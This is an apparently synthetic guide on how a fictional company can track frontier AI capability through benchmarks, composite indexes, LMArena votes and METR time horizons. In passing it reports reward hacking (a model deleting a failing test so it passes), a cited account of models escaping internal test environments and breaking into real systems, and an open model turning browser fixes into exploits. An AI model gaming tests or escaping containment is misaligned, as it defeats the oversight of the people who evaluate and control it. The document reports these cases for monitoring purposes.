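# Monitoring frontier AI capability from public sources: evaluations, compute data and lab publications

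## What the unit has to find out, and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Frontier AI monitoring means tracking how capable these models are and how quickly they improve. Much of the evidence is free. Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR test models and publish the results, government institutes in Britain and the United States run their own tests, and the developers (the "labs") publish long reports when they release a model. A small unit inside an ordinary company has access to most of this material, but there is far too much to read, and most of it has no bearing on the company's decisions.

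So the unit should start from decisions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise advises settling why you are testing before you pick a test, because the purpose shapes every later choice. The Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this for people who run evaluations, but it applies equally to people who only read them.

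### Three decisions, three questions

Tarnbrook is an invented software and services firm of 2,000 people. It builds and maintains software for insurers and hospitals, and hosts much of it on its own servers.

About 350 of Tarnbrook's engineers only maintain clients' older software. The staffing plan for 2027 assumes that AI tools will do the jobs an engineer would finish within an hour and that people will do the longer ones, so the firm intends to hire 60 junior engineers next summer. Public sources can't settle whether it should, but they can help answer a narrower question: *how long a software task can a model that Tarnbrook can buy finish dependably on its own, and how fast is that length growing?* METR publishes a measure close to this, called the time horizon. The answer also helps the firm decide which maintenance jobs to automate first.

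The security team allows itself 30 days to install routine updates on the servers. That window is based on the assumption that a scarce specialist needs some weeks to turn a published fix into a working attack. The question here is *what attacks can a freely downloadable model carry out, at what price, and how many months do such models run behind the best closed ones?* Downloadable models matter because their developers publish the parameters (hence "open-weight"), so anyone can run a copy and no company can cut off a criminal who does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The result refutes the assumption behind the 30-day window, at least for one large and well-maintained program.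 It doesn't establish what Tarnbrook's own window should be, because a browser isn't a hospital records server.

The third decision concerns the supplier. Tarnbrook buys its AI from a single American lab, on a contract that renews each June, and wants to know *how far the supplier's best model leads the alternatives on work like Tarnbrook's, and whether the lead will outlast the contract.* Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale estimated from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures are relevant to whether Tarnbrook should pay for a closed model at all. The security question depends instead on the lag in cyber capabilities, which Epoch AI puts at six to seven months.

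Public scores help much less in choosing between two leading labs. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and Lambert observes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that their headline scores differed only slightly and didn't show which to use. People told the two apart by using them. Tarnbrook can make a shortlist from public evidence, but will then have to try the candidates on its own code.

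For each question the unit should write down beforehand which answer would change the decision. If no plausible answer would, the question can go.

### Three kinds of evidence, early and late

Test results are the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but they tend to come late. An outside tester usually has to wait for the release and then get the model to run properly, which is hard. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how companies that host open models serve the newest ones noticeably worse than established ones. The bugs behind this go away with time, but testers want to publish right away.

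Inputs come earliest, and include chips, data centres, money and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A lab needs all of these before it has the model, so a large new data centre can give many months' warning of a bigger one. The warning is vague, though, because nobody can tell from a count of chips whether the next model will be better at repairing old insurance software.

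Developers report a model's test results and risks in a system card, and Anthropic publishes one with each release. In February 2026 it said it also expected to publish a company-wide risk report every three to six months. A system card comes out on release day, before most independent tests, and a risk report can reveal a model that nobody outside the lab has seen. However, the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

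Tarnbrook plans staffing a year ahead, so it needs information on inputs as well as test results, to give it a measured trend and some reason to think the trend will or won't continue. The security team can't wait for a trend, and a single credible disclosure of a new attack should be enough to prompt a review of the 30-day rule.

### From task to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers.

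To run it, a program puts each question from the dataset, with its four options, into a template that tells the model how to answer. The program sends this prompt to the model along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the reply is. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. A filter extracts the chosen letter, a scorer compares it with the answer key, and the program averages the results over all the questions. *Concepts & Architecture*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source tool lm-evaluation-harness, describes much the same process. Testers usually repeat the whole run between 8 and 32 times and average the results again.

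Even a test this simple can be run in different ways. Epoch AI found that four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond used four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it varied prompt and temperature for one open OpenAI model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, because a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, and so a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. If a salesman shows Tarnbrook a 3-point lead on a single run of GPQA-Diamond, that is little evidence that the model is better.

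Results from tests of agents, meaning models that act over many steps, also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems, and automatic tests decide whether the model's repair works. A model can't repair a codebase in one reply, so the scaffold lets it open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error and try again. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold alone shifts the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Each score therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold. A plain scaffold, the same for every model, is usually enough for comparing suppliers. For the staffing question, Tarnbrook would rather see results from a leading commercial product, because its engineers would be using one.

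Elicitation means choosing a model's prompts, tools and budget so that a test shows what it can do. Epoch AI cites a large effect reported by the Chinese developer MiniMax on tau-bench, where the model under test deals with a simulated user. MiniMax found a difference of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one, so anyone who tested the model through the standard interface would have badly underrated it. Testers can also overrate a model by adjusting their prompts until they fit the particular questions. The International Network therefore recommends tuning on one part of the questions and keeping another part, typically 20–30%, untouched for the final score.

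Few of these habits are universal yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US standards institute call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Two scores under the same benchmark's name may come from rather different procedures, so the unit has to check how each was produced before putting them on one chart.

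### Saturation and contamination

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this process in the standard example, MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when random guessing would have earned 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. A manager who saw only the later scores would conclude that AI had stalled, when in fact the test had left little room for scores to rise.

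*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites work by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Labs respond by dropping the old tests from their reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against treating a missing score like this as a poor result. It adds that a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the score would be unflattering. The unit should record such scores as "not reported".

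Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the hypothetical case of a coding test built from problems on a popular tutorial site, where the top-scoring models turn out to be the ones that trained on that site. The scores are stable and reproducible, but they measure memory of particular solutions. Repeating the test won't expose the fault, because a model that has memorised an answer gives it every time. Keeping the questions secret is better protection. NIST began a programme of this kind in August 2026, with blind datasets in a closed environment. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that it starts with image analysis, which is no use to Tarnbrook's maintenance group.

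### What a model can do, and what it usually does

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain repair in 60% of independent attempts. If it gets five attempts and the task counts as solved when at least one works, a rule testers call pass@5, its probability of passing is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If all five must work, the same model's probability of passing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and a headline could truthfully report either number.

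Tarnbrook needs both, for different decisions. An attacker needs only more computing time to try again and will know at once when an exploit works, so one success in five is enough. The security team should therefore look at the best result anyone has got from a model. The maintenance group, by contrast, would be merging the model's repairs into hospital software, where somebody has to find and undo each wrong one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a system counts as usable when it behaves predictably, and that working once isn't enough. For staffing decisions, the unit should ask for at least the average over many attempts.

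Reliability and inclination are both part of what a model usually does. Testers study inclination with propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, most strong coding models could make a failing test pass by deleting the test. Testers have to measure separately how often a given model does this without being told to, because a high coding score gives no assurance about it.

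### Models on sale and models in the lab

All of this assumes that people outside the lab can access the model, which is often not the case. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the labs appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them, and that some models never leave the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes "internally deployed" models, which do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, from "unreleased" models, which only the lab can use, so a model on public sale can also be internally deployed.

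One lab has given figures on how far an unreleased model is ahead of its public one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, described a "Model 2" that staff were using heavily for coding and data generation and that the company had no plans to release. 吕 (2026) gives the scores in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On CoBench, a set of 449 real research and development problems from Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's public flagship. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff entirely would score at least 85%. But on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Model 2 led by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error.

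The two measures rank the older models differently. The earlier Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 on CoBench, with 54.8%, but trailed it on the index. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before because, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. The fair reading for August is a modest lead, with considerable doubt.

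By late November the lead seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Anonymous insiders are weak evidence about the size of a gap, but there is also public work to consider. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was holding back its newest model while it built better safeguards, and was limiting employees' use of it too.

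For Tarnbrook's staffing and supplier questions, a model it can't buy is only a hint of what may be sold later. The security question is different because a model can do damage even if it never goes on sale. Johnson describes a summer in which models from several labs got out of their internal test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. The unit should therefore record when public evidence of each frontier model first appeared and when Tarnbrook could first buy it, though Model 2 may never have a purchase date.

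## Choosing composite indexes and leaderboards: Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and others

A single benchmark is useful for a year or two, until the best models saturate it. A composite index lasts longer, because its publisher combines many benchmarks into one number and keeps adding harder ones. A composite index also suits a small unit, which can follow two or three numbers but not sixty. But publishers combine scores in quite different ways, so an index that is good for tracking a trend may be poor for choosing a supplier.

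### Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps benchmark results in a free database, the Benchmarking Hub. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests from the hub that are used to calculate its index, the ECI. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath. It copies scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards, usually run by the people who built the test. Scores for the other 14 come from the model developers' own reports.

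The last group deserves suspicion because a developer can leave out a bad result. But almost all of its tests are old ones such as MMLU, which help to place early models on the scale and hardly affect the scores of today's leaders. The exception is Cybench, a security test, and Tarnbrook's security team should know that its scores come from the labs.

Epoch AI uses the same documented settings for every model in the tests it runs, and it repeats most runs (16 times for GPQA Diamond). For most of these tests, anyone can read the log, which shows each prompt, each reply and how the program scored it. The results sometimes differ a lot from the developer's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but couldn't say which ones, since testers often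 don't publish their prompt and temperature. The error bars on the hub's charts show one standard error, so a 95% margin is about twice as wide as the bars.

How soon a new model appears varies. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases but doesn't say how many days scoring takes, and for outside tests it has to wait for the leaderboards' owners. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind the ECI on 2 December, using data that ended on 17 November. It therefore lacked Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both new and near the top. Tarnbrook can measure the delay by recording the release date and the date of the first ECI score for each of the next half-dozen big releases. Epoch AI's own runs never include models that a lab keeps internal.

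Epoch AI's *Use this data* (2024) offers the database as CSV files or through a small Python library. The library keeps the links between models, tests and sources that are lost in the CSV files. The licence is Creative Commons Attribution, so Tarnbrook can copy the data into its reports if it credits Epoch AI. Results from outside projects keep their original licences, which Tarnbrook should read before sending a client any chart that uses those results.

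### How the ECI turns scores into one scale

Suppose one model has taken tests X and Y and another has taken Y and Z. Averaging their scores would be meaningless, since Z may be far harder than X. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its solution, item response theory, from educational testing. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Together they give the score to expect:

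expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, the expected score depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty. When the gap is 0, the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 50%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%, so the first two units of capability raise the score by 38 points and the next two by only 10. Another two would add less than 2 points, which is too little to detect on a test of a few hundred questions. The curve is S-shaped and flat at both ends, and saturation is the flat part at the top.

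Epoch AI can use the same formula in reverse to compare models that have never taken the same test. If the slope is still 1 and model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, its gaps are 2 and 0, so the hard test is 2 units more difficult. If model B has taken only the hard test and scored 88%, it is 2 units above A. We can then predict that B would score 98% on the easy test.

Real scores are noisy and slopes differ, so chains of this kind never agree exactly. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, by finding which combinations of values are plausible given the whole table of scores. The fit uses only those scores, not release dates or computing power, so a rise in ECI scores over time can't come from an assumed trend.

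The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, so the predicted scores do too. Stretching the scale also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, provided the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A unit on this scale is much smaller than in the examples above, so the slopes are low: 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

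These slopes help to interpret the 8-point gap between open and closed models. In its worked comparison, Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a model 4 points below that difficulty should score about 30%, and one 4 points above it about 70%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 42% and 58%. An 8-point lead can therefore mean a difference of 40 percentage points on one test and 16 on another, and almost no difference near the flat ends of the curve. For this reason, Tarnbrook should not convert ECI points into "percent better".

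Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for faulty questions. Random choice on a four-option test earns 25%, so 25% becomes zero, and a raw 77% becomes (77 − 25) / 75, or 69%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so the best possible score on those tiers was 57%, which Epoch AI rescales to 100%.

The index currently covers 264 models. To qualify, a model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%, because scores at the flat ends of the curve contain little information. Each ECI comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their values. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. If the intervals of two suppliers'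 models mostly overlap, the claim log (the unit's dated record of reported results) should show a tie.

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so an old model's score may shift slightly even though nobody has retested it. The set of tests has also grown, from nearly 40 when the index launched to 59. Part of the difference between a score saved in March and one saved in October therefore comes from the refitting. Tarnbrook should save the whole file with its date at each download, and take both scores from the same file whenever it compares two models.

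Epoch AI also takes a model's highest score on each benchmark, across all levels of thinking effort and all hosting companies, so the ECI may combine results from different settings. That suits the security team's question, but it overstates the performance Tarnbrook's engineers would get from a model they run at medium effort to save money.

#### How far to trust a single number

Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be as impressive at 140 as at 100. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do with IQ. I think the formula shows that the objection is correct, because a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor anywhere on the scale, and the intervals are equal only in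 that sense.

Using a single number also assumes that a model good at one kind of task is good at the others. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities instead of one. By summer 2026 the best models had passed every group of humans in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were only about level with a skilled generalist on agentic work, and still behind human experts on "fluid intelligence". The agentic result matters most for Tarnbrook's staffing plan, but the general ECI blends it with the others.

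Epoch AI publishes separate ECIs for software engineering, mathematics and cyber security, all on the same scale as the general index. The software version uses a subset of the general index's tests, so it gives a closer look at the same evidence. The Cyber ECI adds many security tests that the general index lacks, which makes it a partly independent source.

Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than makers of closed models. If so, the gap between open and closed models is larger than the index shows. Tarnbrook should treat the four-month lag as a lower estimate when it considers whether an open model could replace its supplier's.

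### Artificial Analysis and the cost of a score

Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests models and sells research about them. Its Intelligence Index is an ordinary weighted average, with weights that the firm chooses. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, current since November 2026:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
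| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across simulated apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes fit to merge into real projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Difficult physics problems | 10% |
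| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with the option to decline | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% |

Fixed weights let you calculate how much each test contributes to a change in the total score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Astra gained 19 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10% and so accounts for about 2 of the 6 index points. About 2 more came from AA-Omniscience, where Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm defines this rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, when it fails to answer correctly. About a third of the total gain therefore came from guessing less. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations.

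An index total can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers, as AA-Omniscience shows. It contributes to the index twice: accuracy has a weight of 10%, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has 5%. Suppose two models each answer half of the 3,000 questions correctly. On the other 1,500, the first gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and otherwise declines to answer, while the second gives a wrong answer 90% of the time. The first gives 150 wrong answers and the second 1,350, yet the difference is worth only 4 points on the index. The second model could offset it by scoring 40 points higher on Terminal-Bench. A team that writes hospital software would hardly regard the two as equal, so Tarnbrook should log the hallucination rate separately.

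Cost is also worth logging separately, and the firm's cost figures are probably the best reason for a buyer to follow the index. Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, but Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable. The open model GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra tied at 42, with average costs of $0.25 and $1.40 respectively. Because these figures are for the index's own tasks, Tarnbrook can use the ratios to decide which models to try, but should measure the actual cost on its own repairs.

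Scores also depend on the effort setting. On the current version of the index, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum. That 14-point spread is larger than most of the gaps between rival labs, so a score without its effort setting isn't worth recording.

The firm's separate Coding Agent Index is more relevant to the maintenance group because it tests models inside the products engineers use. In September, Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code tied at 62, with Astra about 40% cheaper per task. The tie is a reason to put both on Tarnbrook's shortlist, but not to switch supplier on quality alone.

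#### Changing versions and hired graders

Artificial Analysis revises the index often, with nine versions in 2026, including four in September. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points in August. A month later the same model had 51, because the firm had replaced easier tests with harder ones. A similar change in January lowered top scores from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Combining old and new scores on one chart would make AI appear to have got worse.

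The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses these scores in a gallery of model designs, and his record-keeping is worth copying. He stores the index version and download date with every score, keeps the versions in separate fields, and enters "N/A" where a model has no score under the new version (Raschka, 2026). On 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5.0 total. Any index of this type has this problem, because scores from before a major revision can't be compared with those after it. Epoch AI puts old and new models on a single scale each time it refits the ECI, so the ECI is the better choice for tracking a trend.

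An OpenAI model acts as a judge on GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 45% of the weight. On factual questions it only compares answers with a key, so it has little room to favour OpenAI's models. It has more room when applying FrontierCode's rubric, although automatic tests determine part of that score. For AA-Briefcase, the firm uses judges from three labs to reduce any bias towards one family of models.

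The scores and methods are free to read. The firm's full quarterly reports require a subscription, which started at $3,000 a quarter in 2025, but a free version covers the highlights. The firm also offers AI labs paid help with their launches, including "independent validation". Earning money from the companies it ranks gives the firm a conflict of interest, which its detailed public methodology partly remedies. Tarnbrook can start without a subscription.

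### What votes on LMArena measure

LMArena, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). It converts the votes into scores with a formula much like the ECI's, but with a rival model in place of the benchmark. On this scale, called Elo, as in chess, a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the leader 64% of the time.

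A test scored by users' votes has no ceiling, and its questions are always new. But voters reward whatever looks good to them, and someone comparing two fixes to an insurance system usually can't tell at a glance which one will later corrupt a record.

The best-known criticism is that a few favoured companies tested many variants of a model in private and published only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reported this after examining 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 variants. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, even if all the variants are equally good.

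LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted that private testing took place but disputed that it was secret or reserved for a few companies. It said the policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Cohere, which presents *The Leaderboard Illusion* as its own work and competes on the leaderboard, had tested nine variants in 2025. LMArena put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

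A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure of 11 points. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants will on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points, which is close to 11. With an 11-point lead, voters prefer the leader about 52% of the time. That lead can determine which model ranks first on launch day, but it is too small to base a purchase on.

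The critics have the stronger argument about fairness. A rule that lets everyone submit many variants still favours companies with many to submit, as LMArena more or less concedes when it notes that larger labs develop more models. If the variants do differ, a lab that picks the top scorer is selecting for what voters like. LMArena says this helps providers find their best models. That may be true for a chatbot maker, but a more popular model may not be a better one for Tarnbrook's purposes.

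LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" if the company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model has received 2,000 votes after release. The monitoring unit should leave such scores out of the log until the label is removed.

### Picking two or three that don't share inputs

Agreement between two indexes is strong evidence only if they use different tests. The simplest check is to compare their components and add up the weights of those they share. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam all feed the ECI, and versions of the same three make up 35% of the Intelligence Index. The overlap is looser than that figure suggests, because the editions differ and Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations. Even so, when both indexes rise after a release, Tarnbrook has weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would provide.

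Indexes can overlap completely. Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for single professions, including one for finance and accounting that might appeal to a firm with insurance clients. These indexes reweight tests that Artificial Analysis already runs, including AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, so an error in one of those tests would also affect the general index. METR's time horizons and the ECI aren't fully separate either, because the time horizons are one of the ECI's 59 inputs, though one input in 59 won't move the index much.

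Home-made averages tend to make this worse. Vyas's *LLM Benchmark Results* combines the Intelligence Index, the ECI, a multimodal index from Vals AI and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is already part of the ECI, so it counts twice. Averaging also hides disagreements between the indexes, which are often the most useful thing a unit can find. If a model ranks second on one index and ninth on another, somebody should check the component scores to find out why.

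It is better to use each index for one purpose. Tarnbrook needs one with a long, consistent history, and the ECI is the obvious choice. The general version can track the lag between open and closed models, the software version can inform the staffing trend, and the Cyber ECI can serve the security team. For the contract renewal in June, Tarnbrook also needs an index that reports prices and current products. It can rely mainly on the Coding Agent Index for this, and log cost per task and the hallucination rate beside it. A third index is worth the time only if it uses a different kind of evidence. Votes on LMArena qualify, since Epoch AI leaves Elo-type scores out of the ECI, but Tarnbrook would need them only if it were choosing a model to chat with its clients' customers.

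The unit should put its choice of rankings in writing before the next big release and keep to it for a year, because there are so many rankings that the current supplier will nearly always come first on at least one.

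## Using METR's time horizons

An index such as the ECI can show that one model is ahead of another, but its points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a research nonprofit, measures capability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This is the most relevant public figure for Tarnbrook's staffing question, because the staffing plan also sorts jobs by how long they take an engineer.

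METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. It used task length because AI agents often seemed to have the skill for each single step but to struggle with stringing many steps together. On METR's tasks, the time that human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### From human times to a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR's web page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the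 geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

METR's human timings have gaps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It reports that a typical task had about four human attempts, but that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR next tries the model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and on how much text it may process. A program scores every run.

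METR then looks for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which scores to change. METR also checks that the model didn't fail merely because its budget was too small.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, to predict a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR reads off the 80% horizon in the same way.

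In an invented example, a model attempts five tasks at each of four lengths. It attempts each task six times, which makes 30 runs per length.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 30 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28 | 14 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success fall to roughly a quarter whenever the tasks get four times longer. A simple curve fits this well, with the odds equal to 4 hours divided by the time a human takes. The odds are even at 4 hours, so the 50% horizon is 4 hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at 1 hour, so the 80% horizon is 1 hour.

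Real curves can be steeper or flatter than this one, so METR estimates two numbers for each model, the 50% horizon *h* and a slope β. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/4. The invented model has a slope of 1, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.8, a flatter curve than the invented model's.

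Tarnbrook's maintenance group should use the 80% figure, although one wrong repair in five is still a lot for hospital software. The group would probably prefer a 99% horizon, but in the example the formula puts it at under two and a half minutes, far below the shortest task anyone tested. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

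Repeated attempts help less than the curve suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Five tries could therefore solve at most about two thirds of these tasks, whereas they would solve 97% of two-hour tasks if GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every try. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering throughout the data. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. If a repair fails twice, Tarnbrook should usually give it to an engineer.

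### What a horizon does not mean

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours. It doesn't mean that the model can run unattended for that long, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing short jobs in bulk. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a manager could split them among a thousand people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

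An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do every job made up of eight-hour days, or any particular share of jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions that need no clarification from a client and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

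The most important point for Tarnbrook is that METR bases its human times on experts who have never seen the project before. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the same claims system for nine years might need 30 minutes. The staffing plan's one-hour jobs are based on how long Tarnbrook's own engineers take, so METR would count many of them as longer than an hour.

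Tarnbrook can estimate the conversion by giving a few newly hired engineers some repairs that colleagues have already completed and comparing the times. If the newcomers take four times as long, the plan's one-hour limit is about four hours on METR's scale.

### Four stages of the measure

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added models to its chart of this trend through the year, but the tasks were becoming too short. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less.

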